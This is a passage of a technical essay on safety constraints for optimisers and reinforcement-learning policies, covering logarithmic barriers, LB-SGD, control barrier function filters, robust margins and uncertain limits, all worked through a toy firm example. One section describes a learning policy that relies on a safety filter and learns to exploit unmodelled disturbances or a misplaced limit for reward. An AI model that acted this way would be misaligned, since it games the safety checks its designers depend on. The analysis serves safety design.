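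The best load within the limit therefore earns at most μ more than x₀. With m constraints, each barrier adds μ to this bound, so the loss is at most mμ.

Zeng and Zhang (2018) point out in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* that a small μ makes the loss small but the solution hard to find. At μ = 11 and a gap of 1, moving the load 0.01 closer to the limit raises the barrier's inward push from 11 to 11.1. At μ = 0.11 and a gap of 0.011, the same move raises it from about 10 to about 111. Zeng and Zhang therefore recommend a moderate μ. They used a fixed barrier to limit how far a policy could change in one training update, not to limit safety costs. Their version of PPO finished with higher rewards than the standard one in 34 of 49 Atari games.

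### Interior-point policy optimisation

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) applies the barrier to reinforcement learning with cost budgets. Its method, interior-point policy optimisation, adds log(d − C)/t to PPO's objective for each constraint, where C is the policy's expected cost and d is its budget. Here t = 1/μ, so a larger t means a weaker barrier. The barrier acts on expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the budget.

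Liu and colleagues state that the method loses at most m/t, the same bound as mμ. Their proof takes a policy where the combined objective has zero slope and assumes that it maximises the Lagrangian with the multipliers held fixed. That step is valid in a concave problem, but with a neural network a point of zero slope may be only a local optimum, so the proof does not establish the bound for the policies in their experiments.

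In one of those experiments, Point Gather, a simulated robot collects apples while avoiding bombs. Liu and colleagues set a budget of one bomb per episode on average and compared their method, interior-point policy optimisation, with CPO, which also appears in Tetteh and Fleming's tests. A randomly initialised policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode. CPO raised that to about 1, the limit of its budget, while interior-point policy optimisation reduced it to about 0.25. Both earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained algorithms they were based on.

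The gap formula may explain this result. If hitting more bombs would barely increase the reward, the pressure is close to zero and even a weak barrier leaves a wide gap. But the two methods also build on different learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which could account for part of the difference. The result is little evidence of how a barrier performs when exceeding the budget would greatly increase the reward.

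The method also kept within two budgets at once when the designers added a second kind of harmful object. In tests with different values of t, a larger t led to higher reward and higher cost, as the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues use this pattern to search for a suitable t, usually starting from the largest total reward available. That starting point could be risky because the gap is 1/(t × pressure). Multiplying every reward by ten would raise both t and the pressure tenfold and shrink the gap a hundredfold, unless the algorithm rescales rewards or the search corrects t.

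### Steps that cannot cross the limit

A barrier makes every point beyond the limit unavailable, but a learning algorithm moves in steps and can jump over it. Suppose the firm is at 9.9 with μ = 0.11. Its pressure is 10.1 and the barrier subtracts 0.11/0.1 = 1.1, so the net slope is 9. An algorithm that moves by 0.1 times the slope would land on 10.8, beyond the limit of 10.

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, LB-SGD, for problems where even a trial must not break the limit, such as tuning a machine that would fail if it overheated. The objective and constraints are unknown in advance, so the algorithm estimates them from noisy measurements. At each step it follows the slope of the barrier objective, but only far enough that each constraint keeps at least half its slack,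 the distance left before the limit.

Let α be the slack, θ the slope of the constraint in the direction of the step, and M an upper bound on how fast that slope can change. The distance moved must be no more than

α / (2|θ| + √(αM)).

Because α and θ come from measurements, the algorithm uses a low estimate of α and a high estimate of θ for safety. A second cap keeps the step within the region where the barrier's slope changes slowly enough for the algorithm to make progress. The designer has to supply M, and the guarantee fails if the real constraint bends more sharply than M allows.

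For the firm, the constraint is a straight line with slope 1, so M can be zero and each step can use up at most half the gap. Starting from 8, the firm could reach at most 9 on the first step, 9.5 on the second and 9.75 on the third. The halving rule alone would let it get arbitrarily close to 10, but the barrier prevents this. With μ = 11 and exact measurements, the barrier's push exceeds the pressure whenever the gap is below 1, so any step from there moves the firm away from the limit. A step from a gap of 1 or more leaves a gap of at least 0.5, so if the firm starts at 8, its gap can never fall below 0.5.

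With several constraints, a step away from one may lead towards another. The proof by Usmanova and colleagues follows the product of the slacks of the nearby constraints. Once the smallest slack falls below a certain fraction of μ, this product cannot shrink on the next step. The result is that, with high probability, every slack stays above cμ, where

c = ½ · (l / (4L(2m + 1)))ᵐ.

In this formula, m is the number of constraints, L is the steepest slope of the objective or any constraint, and l measures how quickly the optimiser can move away from all nearby constraints at once. Even if l equals L, its best possible value, c is about 0.04 for one constraint and about three billionths for five constraints. The actual distances may be far larger, but the proof guarantees only a small distance when there are many constraints. A steeper objective can also raise L and lower the guarantee, which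 is consistent with the gap formula.

The proof requires that there is always a single direction that leads away from every nearby constraint. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, give an example in which this fails. The task is to minimise y while keeping both y³ + x and y³ − 2x at or above zero. The permitted region narrows to a sharp point at the optimum, x = y = 0, where the gradients of the two constraints point in opposite directions. With a barrier of strength μ, the optimiser settles with slacks of 162μ³ and 324μ³. At μ = 0.01 the smaller slack is only 0.00016, and cutting μ tenfold shrinks both slacks a thousandfold.

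### Noise near the edge

The barrier's push is μ divided by the gap, so errors in measuring the gap matter more as the gap shrinks. Suppose the true gap is 1 and μ = 11, so the correct push is 11. A reading of 1.5 gives a push of 7.3 and a reading of 0.5 gives 22. These average 14.7, even though the two measurement errors cancel. A reading of 0.01 gives 1,100, and a reading of −0.5 gives −22, which pushes the firm towards the limit. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues replaced any reading below a small positive number with that number, which limits the size of the push and stops it changing sign.

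The proof requires the algorithm to average many measurements at each step. The permitted noise in the slack shrinks in proportion to μ², and averaging n measurements reduces noise only by a factor of √n, so n grows as 1/μ⁴. Halving μ therefore requires about 16 times as many measurements per step, as well as more steps. Halving the target error multiplies the total number of measurements by about 64 in convex problems and 128 in general ones. In general problems, the algorithm may also find only a point where no small move helps.

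Ni and Kamgarpour analysed the same algorithm in constrained Markov decision processes. They prove that, with high probability, every policy tried during training keeps a distance from its cost budgets proportional to μ. They also prove that the final policy is close to the best one if the policies keep exploring and the network can represent good enough behaviour. The exploration condition can fail for some common policy types as they become nearly deterministic.

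LB-SGD needs more samples to stay safe during training. For a target error of ε, the number grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, while the best comparable method needs about 1/ε⁴. Reducing the target error tenfold therefore takes about a million times as many samples with LB-SGD and ten thousand times as many with the other method. The other method, however, only keeps the average violation over the whole of training at zero, so individual policies may exceed the budget. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether a better algorithm or a tighter analysis could lower the 1/ε⁶ figure.

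The researchers also tested LB-SGD in a small grid world, where it kept within the budget throughout training. Interior-point policy optimisation did too, but only after they tuned its step size by hand. LB-SGD computed its step sizes from the samples.

### Three benchmarks and three robots

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with two methods that build a statistical model of the objective and constraints. SafeOpt uses the model to pick points that are likely to be safe, and LineBO does so along one line at a time. The table gives average running times in seconds. In four dimensions, the SafeOpt figures are for a faster variant.

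| Test problem | Dimensions | SafeOpt | LineBO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic objective, linear constraints | 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic objective, linear constraints | 4 | 212.5 | 40.8 | 0.8 |
| Rosenbrock function, quadratic constraints | 4 | 63.0 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| Gaussian objective, one quadratic constraint | 20 | – | 1,038.5 | 2.7 |

LineBO had particular trouble with the last problem because the optimum lay on the boundary. Close to a boundary, few directions are safe and also improve the result, and a method that picks lines at random seldom finds one. When the researchers loosened the constraint so that it no longer mattered, LineBO performed well.

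In all these runs LB-SGD lowered μ by 30 per cent every five or seven steps in the first two problems and by 15 per cent every three steps in the last. It was following the central path to an optimum on the limit. The experiments therefore test whether an optimiser can reach its limit without crossing it on the way, but not whether a barrier can maintain a lasting gap.

A harder test used three simulated robots from Safety Gym, which had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Each robot's policy had about 588,400 parameters and received only camera images as input. The researchers trained the robots on an easy version with a large goal area, then moved them to a harder version with a smaller one. After the switch, a method based on Lagrange multipliers had to relearn its multiplier, and its costs rose rapidly. LB-SGD kept costs within the budget for all three robots but earned slightly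 lower rewards. CPO exceeded the budget on both versions, even after 10 million training steps for two of the robots and 100 million for the third.

These results come from five runs per robot, and the conditions of the safety proof did not hold, because the algorithm estimated costs from a learned world model whose errors do not average out to zero. The robots' good record is evidence that the method tolerates some error of this kind, but no theorem guarantees that it does.

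### Starting inside

The two-stage training also gave LB-SGD the starting point it needs, one that the designer knows to be safe, with some slack in every constraint. The barrier objective is undefined for a firm already running at 10.5, because its gap is negative. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear how to find a safe starting point. In their experiment, they used the policy trained on the easy task, and checked that it remained safe on the harder task before training it further.

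Interior-point policy optimisation has the same difficulty. In Point Gather, the random policy that hit 0.8 bombs was within a budget of 1. Liu and colleagues also ran the task with a budget of 0.1, which such a policy would exceed from the start, making the logarithm undefined. They report that their method ended within this budget, but do not explain how it handled the early rounds.

Methods that act outside the limit avoid this problem. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) class interior-point policy optimisation with penalty methods. They think these methods become too cautious or keep violating the constraint unless someone tunes the penalty carefully. The gap formula explains the caution, because a μ that is too large for the pressure leaves too wide a gap. Noisy cost estimates and steps that are too long can cause violations to persist.

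Belouadah and colleagues combine a Lagrange multiplier with a correction that is zero whenever the policy is within its budget. Outside the budget, the correction pulls the policy back, with more force where cost is less sensitive to changes in the policy. They report faster recovery from violations and higher returns within the budget than leading multiplier and penalty methods. They also prove that the correction leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged. That is an advantage over the barrier if the designer regards the budget as an allowance, but a drawback if the designer wants a gap, because the optimiser still settles on its limit.

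### A barrier around the wrong limit

A barrier keeps the optimiser below the limit that the designer sets, which may not be the true limit. If the machine's true limit is 9.5 and the barrier stands at 10, the firm at 9 is still 0.5 below the true limit. With tenfold earnings, it moves to 9.89 and exceeds the true limit by 0.39. A cost predictor that always reads 1 too low moves the barrier to 11, and the firm then runs at 9.91 instead of 9 with its original earnings. Averaging more readings does not help, since they all contain the same error.

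A designer can add a margin by placing the barrier at 9 instead of 10. With μ = 11 the firm then runs at 8.08, and with tenfold earnings at 8.90. The barrier's extra distance almost disappears as the incentive grows, but the margin of 1 remains. The combination costs the original firm about 21 in earnings, twice as much as the margin alone. It therefore makes sense mainly when the designer needs the barrier for safe learning or expects the incentive to stay within a known range.

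## Do control barrier functions keep a system off the boundary?

A control barrier function keeps an optimiser within its limit, but the optimiser still ends up at the limit unless the designer adds a margin. The function restricts how fast the system may approach the limit, and the permitted speed falls as the system gets closer. A logarithmic barrier, despite the similar name, instead penalises closeness to the limit.

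### A speed limit that falls to zero

Suppose the firm can no longer change its load x instantly. Instead, it chooses the rate of change u, so dx/dt = u. It earns f(x) per unit of time.

The designer picks a function h that is zero or positive at every safe state and negative at every unsafe one. For the firm, h = 10 − x, which is the gap. The control barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer sets. The gap may shrink, but no faster than α times its current size. This keeps the system safe for the following reason.

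1. Multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh).
2. The condition makes the part in brackets zero or positive, so the product never falls.
3. Therefore h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt).
4. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

With α = 1, the condition limits the firm's speed to u ≤ 10 − x. If the firm starts at zero and moves as fast as the rule allows, its distance from the boundary at time t is 10e^(−t). This distance is about 3.7 after one unit of time and 0.07 after five.

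| α | Top speed at load 0 | Gap at t = 5 | Gap at t = 10 | Earnings lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 250 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 125 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0005 | almost 0 | 62.5 |

The condition slows the firm's approach to 10 but lets the gap shrink towards zero. The firm never quite reaches 10, but the pressure ends up effectively at 10, as it did under the plain limit. Multiplying the firm's earnings by ten changes neither its path nor its final load, because the permitted speed depends only on the gap.

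An optimiser that stays near its limit for a long time loses little by using a barrier function, because the condition leaves almost no lasting gap. A common objection is that barrier functions are too conservative, since they slow a system down long before it is in danger. For the firm, this slowing has a one-time cost of 125/α compared with jumping straight to 10, as the last column of the table shows. A fixed margin of 1 costs the firm 10.5 in every unit of time, so after 12 units it has cost more than the barrier function with α = 1 ever will.

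### How a safety filter applies the condition

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. The controller proposes an action, and the filter changes it as little as possible so that it meets the condition. For the firm, the filter solves

minimise (u − p)² subject to u ≤ α(10 − x),

where p is the proposed speed. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and straight-line constraints, which computers solve quickly. Here the answer is simply the smaller of p and α(10 − x). With α = 1, a proposal of 5 passes unchanged at a load of 4, where the firm may move at up to 6. At a load of 8 the filter cuts it to 2.

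The same logic works with many variables. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) gives the solution for a linear system with one linear constraint. If the proposal meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter adds a correction in a fixed direction, just large enough to meet the condition.

The size of the correction can show the pressure. Suppose the firm follows the slope of its earnings and proposes a speed of 20 − x. With α = 1, the filter passes 10 − x and removes 10. At the limit, the firm proposes a speed of 10 and the filter passes zero, so the correction equals the pressure of 10. A firm with a best load of 7 would need no correction once it reached that load.

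Digital controllers act in steps, so they use a version of the condition that compares one step with the next:

h(next) ≥ (1 − s) · h(now), with s above 0 and at most 1.

In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) present s as a way for the designer to make the filter less conservative. At s = 1 the filter only checks that the next state is safe, and the firm may jump from 0 to 10 at once. At s = 0.5 it can reach 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, the same halving rule that capped the steps of LB-SGD. At s = 0.1 it can reach only 1 on the first step. They recommend small values for systems with slow actuators or noisy measurements, and large values when it matters most to follow the original controller closely. Even at 0.1, though, the gap is down to 0.05 after 50 steps, so s changes how quickly the firm approaches the boundary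 but not where it ends up.

Unlike a logarithmic barrier, the condition is also defined outside the limit. At a load of 10.5, h is −0.5, so with α = 1 the load has to fall at a rate of at least 0.5. The excess then halves about every 0.7 units of time. Wabersich and colleagues prove a similar recovery for linear systems, provided the state is still in a larger region from which the controller has enough power to return it. They also ran their filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the slowest calculation took 28.04 microseconds.

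### Limits that a system cannot stop at

Choosing h is harder when a system has momentum. Suppose the firm can slow the rise of its load by at most 1 per unit of time. If the load is 5 and rising at a speed of 4, it will rise by at least another 4²/2 = 8 before it stops, reaching 13. The firm can no longer keep the load under the limit of 10, even though the load is still 5 below it.

A suitable function has to include the stopping distance. For a rising load,

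h = 10 − x − v²/2,

where v is the current speed. In the example h is −3, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. The general requirement is that every state with h at or above zero must have some available action that keeps h there. Engineers call a set of states with this property control invariant.

Finding such a set for a complex machine is often the hardest part of the work. Wabersich and colleagues start from a control invariant set that existing software can compute, and define h as 1 minus the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. So h is 0.5 halfway from the centre to the edge, zero on the edge and negative beyond it. The method keeps the exact shape of the set, so it adds no extra caution, but it applies only to linear systems with convex constraints.

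### Where a lasting gap comes from

The proof that h stays at or above zero assumes that the filter's model of the load's motion is exact. Suppose a constant disturbance pushes the load outwards at a speed of 0.2, so that dx/dt = u + 0.2. With α = 1 and the firm moving as fast as the filter allows, the load comes to rest where 10 − x + 0.2 = 0, at x = 10.2.

To prevent this, the designer can subtract a robust margin c from the permitted speed, so that u ≤ 10 − x − c.

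| Margin in the permitted speed | Disturbance | Load settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.2 outwards | 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 outwards | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 outwards | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 inwards | 9.5 |

With a margin of 0.3 the rule becomes u ≤ 9.7 − x, which is the ordinary barrier condition for a limit of 9.7. The lasting gap therefore comes from the margin, not the barrier function. In general, a constant margin of c in speed works like a fixed margin of c/α in load. At 9.7 the firm loses about 3 per unit of time and its pressure is 10.3, as if the designer had moved the limit to 9.7.

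Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, distinguish two ways of dealing with disturbances. One, input-to-state safety, accepts that a bounded disturbance may carry the system a bounded distance past its limit, such as the firm's 0.2. This is usually less conservative, but the small violations it tends to allow may be unacceptable where safety is critical. The other subtracts the effect of the worst possible disturbance, as tube MPC does. For the firm that means a margin of 0.2, so it settles on the limit in the worst case and 0.2 inside it when there is no disturbance.

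Freire and colleagues take the worst-case approach and build h from what they call a dynamic safety margin. They start with a simple backup controller that can steer the system to a chosen target and hold it there. The dynamic safety margin is the closest the system would come to its limit under the worst possible disturbance if the backup controller kept its current target.

Suppose the firm's backup controller moves the load x towards a target v at a speed of v − x, and disturbances change that speed by at most 0.2 in either direction. After time t, the load is at most 0.2(1 − e^(−t)) from its undisturbed path, and this bound approaches 0.2 over time. If the load starts at 8 with a target of 9.5, it never exceeds 9.7, so the dynamic margin is 0.3. A target of 9.9 could take the load to 10.1, so the filter would not allow it. The highest permitted target is 9.8.

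The filter chooses the action and the movement of the target together. It always has at least one permitted choice, because the system can keep its target and follow the backup controller. This avoids a common failure of worst-case methods, in which the tightened rules leave no permitted action. The prediction also accounts for momentum, so the designer doesn't have to find a formula for the stopping distance. However, the designer needs a good backup controller and, as with tube MPC, a valid bound on the disturbance.

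### Earning a smaller margin

A worst-case margin can be much larger than a system usually needs. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, propose a filter that starts with a margin known to be safe and reduces it as evidence accumulates. After each step, the filter compares the predicted value of h with the actual one. A margin was large enough for that step if it covered any shortfall in the actual value.

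For each smaller margin on a list, the filter tests the hypothesis that, at every step, the shortfall exceeds the margin with at least some unacceptable probability, such as 10 per cent. An e-value measures the evidence against this hypothesis. In an example from Trakas and colleagues, the e-value starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 after each step that the margin covers. When a shortfall exceeds the margin, the e-value is multiplied by 0.55, which cancels the gain from about 12 covered steps. The filter certifies the margin if the e-value reaches 20, which takes 62 covered steps in a row.

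If the hypothesis is true, the e-value is never expected to rise from one step to the next, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The filter can therefore check the evidence after every step without raising the error rate, which an ordinary significance test does not allow.

A certificate shows only that the risk was acceptable at some time during the test. To use the smaller margin now, the filter needs a bound on how much the risk could have grown since then. This bound depends on how far the current state and action are from the earlier ones and how fast the disturbances can change. If the risk could have grown too much, the filter returns to a larger margin. It also starts new tests at regular intervals to keep its evidence recent.

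Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a maze, running each version 200 times. At each step, they allowed at most a 30 per cent risk that a shortfall would exceed the margin. The two certified versions below differ in how tightly they bound the growth of risk. The tight version uses the shapes of the nearby walls and cones.

| Filter | Average margin, % of worst case | Mission time (s) | Steps breaking the condition | Runs exceeding the risk cap |
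|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 | 55.7% | – |
| No margin | 0 | 48.7 | 24.9% | – |
| Quantile tracking | 50 | 51.2 | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, tight bounds | 52 | 51.3 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Certified, loose bounds | 97 | 54.4 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Worst-case margin | 100 | 54.4 | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case margin added 5.7 seconds to the mission, and the certified filter with tight bounds saved 3.1 of those seconds. Quantile tracking, which adjusts the margin to achieve a target error rate on average over time, was just as fast, but the risk rose above the cap at some point in about two-thirds of its runs.

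Certification made almost no difference when the bounds were loose, so most of its benefit depended on detailed knowledge of the robot's surroundings. In the experiment, the filter also had a correct bound on how fast the disturbances could change.

A broken condition means that the robot approached an obstacle faster than the rule allows, though it may not collide with it. Even so, a cap of 30 per cent per step is a weak guarantee over a whole mission. Trakas and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe set, but with these settings it reaches 100 per cent five steps after the earliest possible certificate, so it is uninformative for longer runs. A designer who needs a guarantee for the whole mission would have to set a much lower cap, which would require more evidence before the margin could be reduced.

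### A filter that is late or too weak

A filter is also a feedback loop, so a delay in its readings can make the system overshoot. Suppose the filter's readings of the firm's load are one unit of time old. With α = 1, it permits a speed of 10 for the whole first unit because it still reads the load as zero. The load reaches 10 at t = 1, peaks at 15 at t = 2, and then falls.

The firm overshoots whenever α times the delay is more than about 0.37, and its swings grow without limit when the product exceeds about 1.57. With the same delay, reducing α to 0.3 prevents any overshoot. Approaching the boundary slowly can therefore be sensible, because it gives the filter time to react.

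The filter must also act at full strength to make the firm's incentive irrelevant. Suppose the firm proposes 20 − x and the machine applies only 90 per cent of the filter's correction. The load then moves at 11 − x and settles at 11. If the firm pursues its earnings ten times as hard and proposes 10(20 − x), the load settles at about 15.3.

Mousavi and colleagues studied both kinds of error for linear systems with one straight-line limit. They multiplied the filter's correction by a factor κ, where 1 means the system applies the correction exactly. Any κ of 1 or more keeps the system within its limit. If κ is below 1, every correction falls short of what the condition requires.

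Too strong a correction can cause a different problem, instability, in which the system drifts away from its target or swings ever more widely around it. To find where this begins, Mousavi and colleagues show that an active filter adds a single feedback loop to the original system. With L(s) as the loop's transfer function, which describes how it responds at each frequency, the system remains stable if

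1 + κL(s) = 0

has no solution s whose real part is zero or positive. Solving for the largest κ gives an exact upper gain limit. Replacing κ with a lag or a delay gives the phase margin, in degrees of a cycle, and the delay margin, in seconds. These margins measure the distance from instability, so they differ from the safety margins that keep a system inside its limit.

| System | Controller | Upper gain limit | Phase margin | Delay margin |
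|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable example | Original | 1.294 | 33.8° | 1.50 s |
| Two-variable example | Redesigned | 6.155 | 90.8° | 1.18 s |
| Aircraft with a roll-rate limit | Original | 1.018 | 2.88° | 1.09 s |
| Aircraft with a roll-rate limit | Redesigned | 16.58 | – | – |

The aircraft's phase margin was about 73 degrees with the filter inactive and less than 3 degrees with it active. A correction 2 per cent too strong would destabilise the active system, and one slightly too weak would violate the safety condition. Mousavi and colleagues fixed this by redesigning the original controller without changing the filter's rule. In the two-variable example, however, their method reduced the delay margin from 1.50 to 1.18 seconds.

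These results matter more for an optimiser that settles on its limit than for an ordinary controller. A controller with a target well inside the limit activates the filter briefly and then moves away from the limit. Mousavi and colleagues assume such a target when they prove that the system converges. The firm's preferred load is 20, so its filter is always active and the system stays in the mode with the smaller stability margins.

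### Filtering the target instead of the action

*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper loss of stability margin. Flight envelope protection keeps an aircraft or missile within the angles, speeds and loads it can withstand. The paper's first example is a simple two-variable system with a limit on how fast the first variable may change. The gain margin was 8.14 decibels and the phase margin 47.2 degrees with the filter inactive, but both were zero at the boundary with the filter active.

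The zeros occur because the system has only one control, and at the boundary the filter uses all of it to hold the rate of change at its limit. This leaves no control to correct the first variable, which drifts at the permitted rate. In the simulations this was temporary, and every trajectory stayed within the limits and reached its target, which was well inside them. But an optimiser with a target beyond the limit would not leave this state.

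Autenrieb and colleagues propose moving the filter so that it changes the target the flight controller receives instead of the control signal. The filter uses a model of how the aircraft and controller respond together. The controller stays as its designers built and certified it, which makes the filter easier to add to an existing aircraft. Moving the filter also avoids unwanted interactions with the controller's internal memory.

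They tested the idea on a simulated missile with limits of 15 degrees either way on its angle to the airflow and 30 degrees per second on its pitch rate. When an oscillating command exceeded what the missile could safely do, the unfiltered system broke both limits and the filtered one stayed within them. In a separate stability analysis with only the pitch-rate limit, the phase margin fell from 72.8 to 44.5 degrees and the gain margin from 16.4 to 7.56 decibels when the filter became active.

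The missile probably kept more of its margin than the simple example, 44.5 degrees rather than zero, because the airflow damps its angle even without the controller, whereas nothing damps the first variable in the simple example. The filter's new position does not explain the difference. The results table assigns the missile's figures to the new filter, while the accompanying text describes a standard one, and Autenrieb and colleagues state that the two behave identically on this linear missile model. With one target and one control, changing the target is another way of choosing the control signal.

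Their more useful safeguard limits how strongly the filter may react to small changes in the state. If its reaction stays below a threshold that they calculate from the original controller, the active system still settles at least as fast as required. A smaller α can help to meet this condition, but it makes the filter intervene earlier.

### A learning policy above the filter

A policy that learns by trial and error behind a filter learns only from the filtered results. Suppose one policy for the firm proposes 10 − x, which the filter passes unchanged, and another proposes 20 − x, which the filter always cuts by 10. Both move at the same speed, earn the same reward and have the same perfect safety record, so training on reward does not teach the second policy where the limit is. If the filter fails, the first policy still stops at 10, but the second continues to 20.

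A small penalty on corrections, such as 0.01 per unit, would make the first policy score higher than the second, because the second would lose reward for proposals that gain it nothing and the first would lose none. A penalty on load above the limit has to match the pressure of 10, but any positive penalty on corrections is enough in this example, because the filter has already removed the benefit of proposing more. With noisy rewards, a very small penalty might have no noticeable effect on learning.

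The charge also reduces the other risks of filtering. If a machine applies only 90 per cent of each correction, a policy that needs no correction is unaffected. But the first policy still settles at 10 with a gap of zero, and it would still earn another 10 per unit of time for each unit by which the limit moved. Even after being trained to respect the limit, it can still benefit if h is wrong.

Disturbances become valuable for the same reason. Suppose the firm can run its machine in two ways, one with no disturbance and one with an outward push of 0.2 that the filter does not account for. The first leads to a load of 10. The second leads to a load of 10.2 and earns about 2 more per unit of time. A policy that tries both will learn to prefer the second, even if it never proposes a forbidden speed. With a robust margin of 0.3, the two loads become 9.7 and 9.9, and the policy still prefers the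 push. The margin therefore has to cover the worst disturbance the policy can seek out, which may be much larger than the average disturbance before training.

Experiments are needed to show how far real policies come to depend on a filter. Trakas and colleagues use a reinforcement learning policy to propose actions, but their comparison varies the margin, not the training. A direct test would train matched policies with no filter, with a filter, and with a filter plus a penalty on corrections, then switch the filter off and count the violations. Designers can also monitor the corrections during training. If they stay large while the reward levels off, the policy is relying on the filter to prevent violations.

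## What does an optimiser do when the limit is uncertain?

A random limit is drawn from a probability distribution, and the optimiser learns its value only after choosing. Suppose the machine's limit is normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The firm knows this distribution when it sets its load, and it pays a fixed fine K if the load exceeds the limit. The firm still has a best load, even though it has no known limit to stop at.

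### Why a random limit acts like a known penalty

1. Let F(x) be the probability that the limit falls below x. At a load of x, the firm pays K with probability F(x) and otherwise pays nothing.
2. Its average fine is therefore K·F(x).
3. A risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about its average result, maximises f(x) − K·F(x).
4. It would maximise exactly the same thing if the designer abolished the limit and charged K·F(x) every time.

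The random limit is therefore equivalent to a penalty that rises smoothly with the load. With K = 200, the firm faces these choices:

| Load | Chance of exceeding the limit | Average fine | Earnings | Earnings after the average fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 115.5 | 115.2 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 4.6 | 128 | 123.4 |
| 9 | 15.9% | 31.7 | 139.5 | 107.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 11 | 84.1% | 168.3 | 159.5 | −8.8 |
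| 20 | almost 100% | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The best load is about 8.05. At that load, a small increase raises earnings and the average fine at the same rate, 11.95 per unit. The firm exceeds the limit 2.6 per cent of the time and keeps 123.5 on average. If the limit were known to be 8.05, the firm would choose the same load, pay no fines and keep 128.6.

The random limit moves the firm back but does not remove its incentive to influence the limit. The firm would gain 11.95 for each unit the designer shifted the whole distribution upwards, compared with 10 under the plain limit. It would also gain about 23 for each unit the designer cut from the standard deviation. Finding out each limit in advance would be worth 26, which gives the firm a reason to probe for it.

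Under the equivalence, a 2 per cent chance of paying 200 counts the same as a 1 per cent chance of paying 400, but people may not treat the two alike. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found that potential violators in a laboratory game responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction. The equivalence is exact for a program that maximises an expected score but only approximate for a human manager.

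### The size of the fine and the spread of the limit

Raising the fine tenfold, to 2,000, moves the firm only from 8.05 to about 7.1, because the probability of exceeding the limit falls quickly as the firm moves lower. If the firm's earnings also rise tenfold, it moves back to 8.05, since only the ratio of fine to earnings matters. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how much the optimiser stands to gain, as with a logarithmic barrier.

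A small fine can be enough to make the firm respect a known limit but not a random one. With K = 60, the firm respects a known limit of 10, because it earns 150 there and would keep only 140 if it ran at 20 and paid the fine. Under the random limit, its best cautious load is about 8.8, which leaves it with about 130 after the average fine, so it does better to ignore the limit and keep 140. The firm respects the known limit if the fine is above 50, but respects the random one only if the fine is above about 71.

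The next table returns to a fine of 200 and varies the standard deviation of the limit.

| Standard deviation | Load | Chance of exceeding the limit | Earnings after the average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 9.71 | 0.2% | 146.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.85 | 1.1% | 135.7 |
| 1 | 8.05 | 2.6% | 123.5 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 6.7% | 102.1 |
| 3.5 | 6.43 | 15.4% | 77.2 |
| 5 | 6.87 | 26.6% | 60.7 |

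At first, the firm lowers its load as the limit becomes more uncertain. But once the limit varies widely, cutting the load by one unit barely reduces the chance of a fine, so the firm raises its load again.

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. Participants over-complied when the threshold varied a little, staying further back than an efficient standard would require, and under-complied when it varied more. Even minimal variation made individual behaviour erratic, which the equation for a risk-neutral firm does not predict. The firm in the table stays below 10 throughout. With this fine it would reach 10 only at a standard deviation of about 8, where a normal distribution often gives impossible negative limits.

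### Two opposing incentives

Uncertain limits are common in law. A rule may require "reasonable" care, for example, and leave a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Calfee and Craswell analysed this problem in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, and published a version of the analysis in 1986. In their model, an activity at level x brings its owner a benefit B(x) and causes other people a loss L(x). The socially best level, x*, is where benefit and loss rise at the same rate, so B′(x*) = L′(x*).

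Suppose the firm's load x causes harm L(x) = x²/2 to its neighbours. The harm rises at the rate x and earnings rise at the rate 20 − x, so the best load is 10, where the harm is 50. A court sets the limit z after the firm has chosen its load. Under full damages, a firm over the limit pays for all the harm, L(x). Under incremental damages, it pays only for the harm beyond what a load of z would have caused, L(x) − L(z). If the firm knows in advance that the limit will be 10, it chooses a load of 10 under either rule.

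If the limit is uncertain, full damages leave the firm with B(x) − F(x)L(x) on average. The slope of this is B′ − F·L′ − F′·L, where F′ is the rate at which the probability of liability rises with the load. At the best level B′ equals L′, so the slope there is

[1 − F]L′ − F′L.

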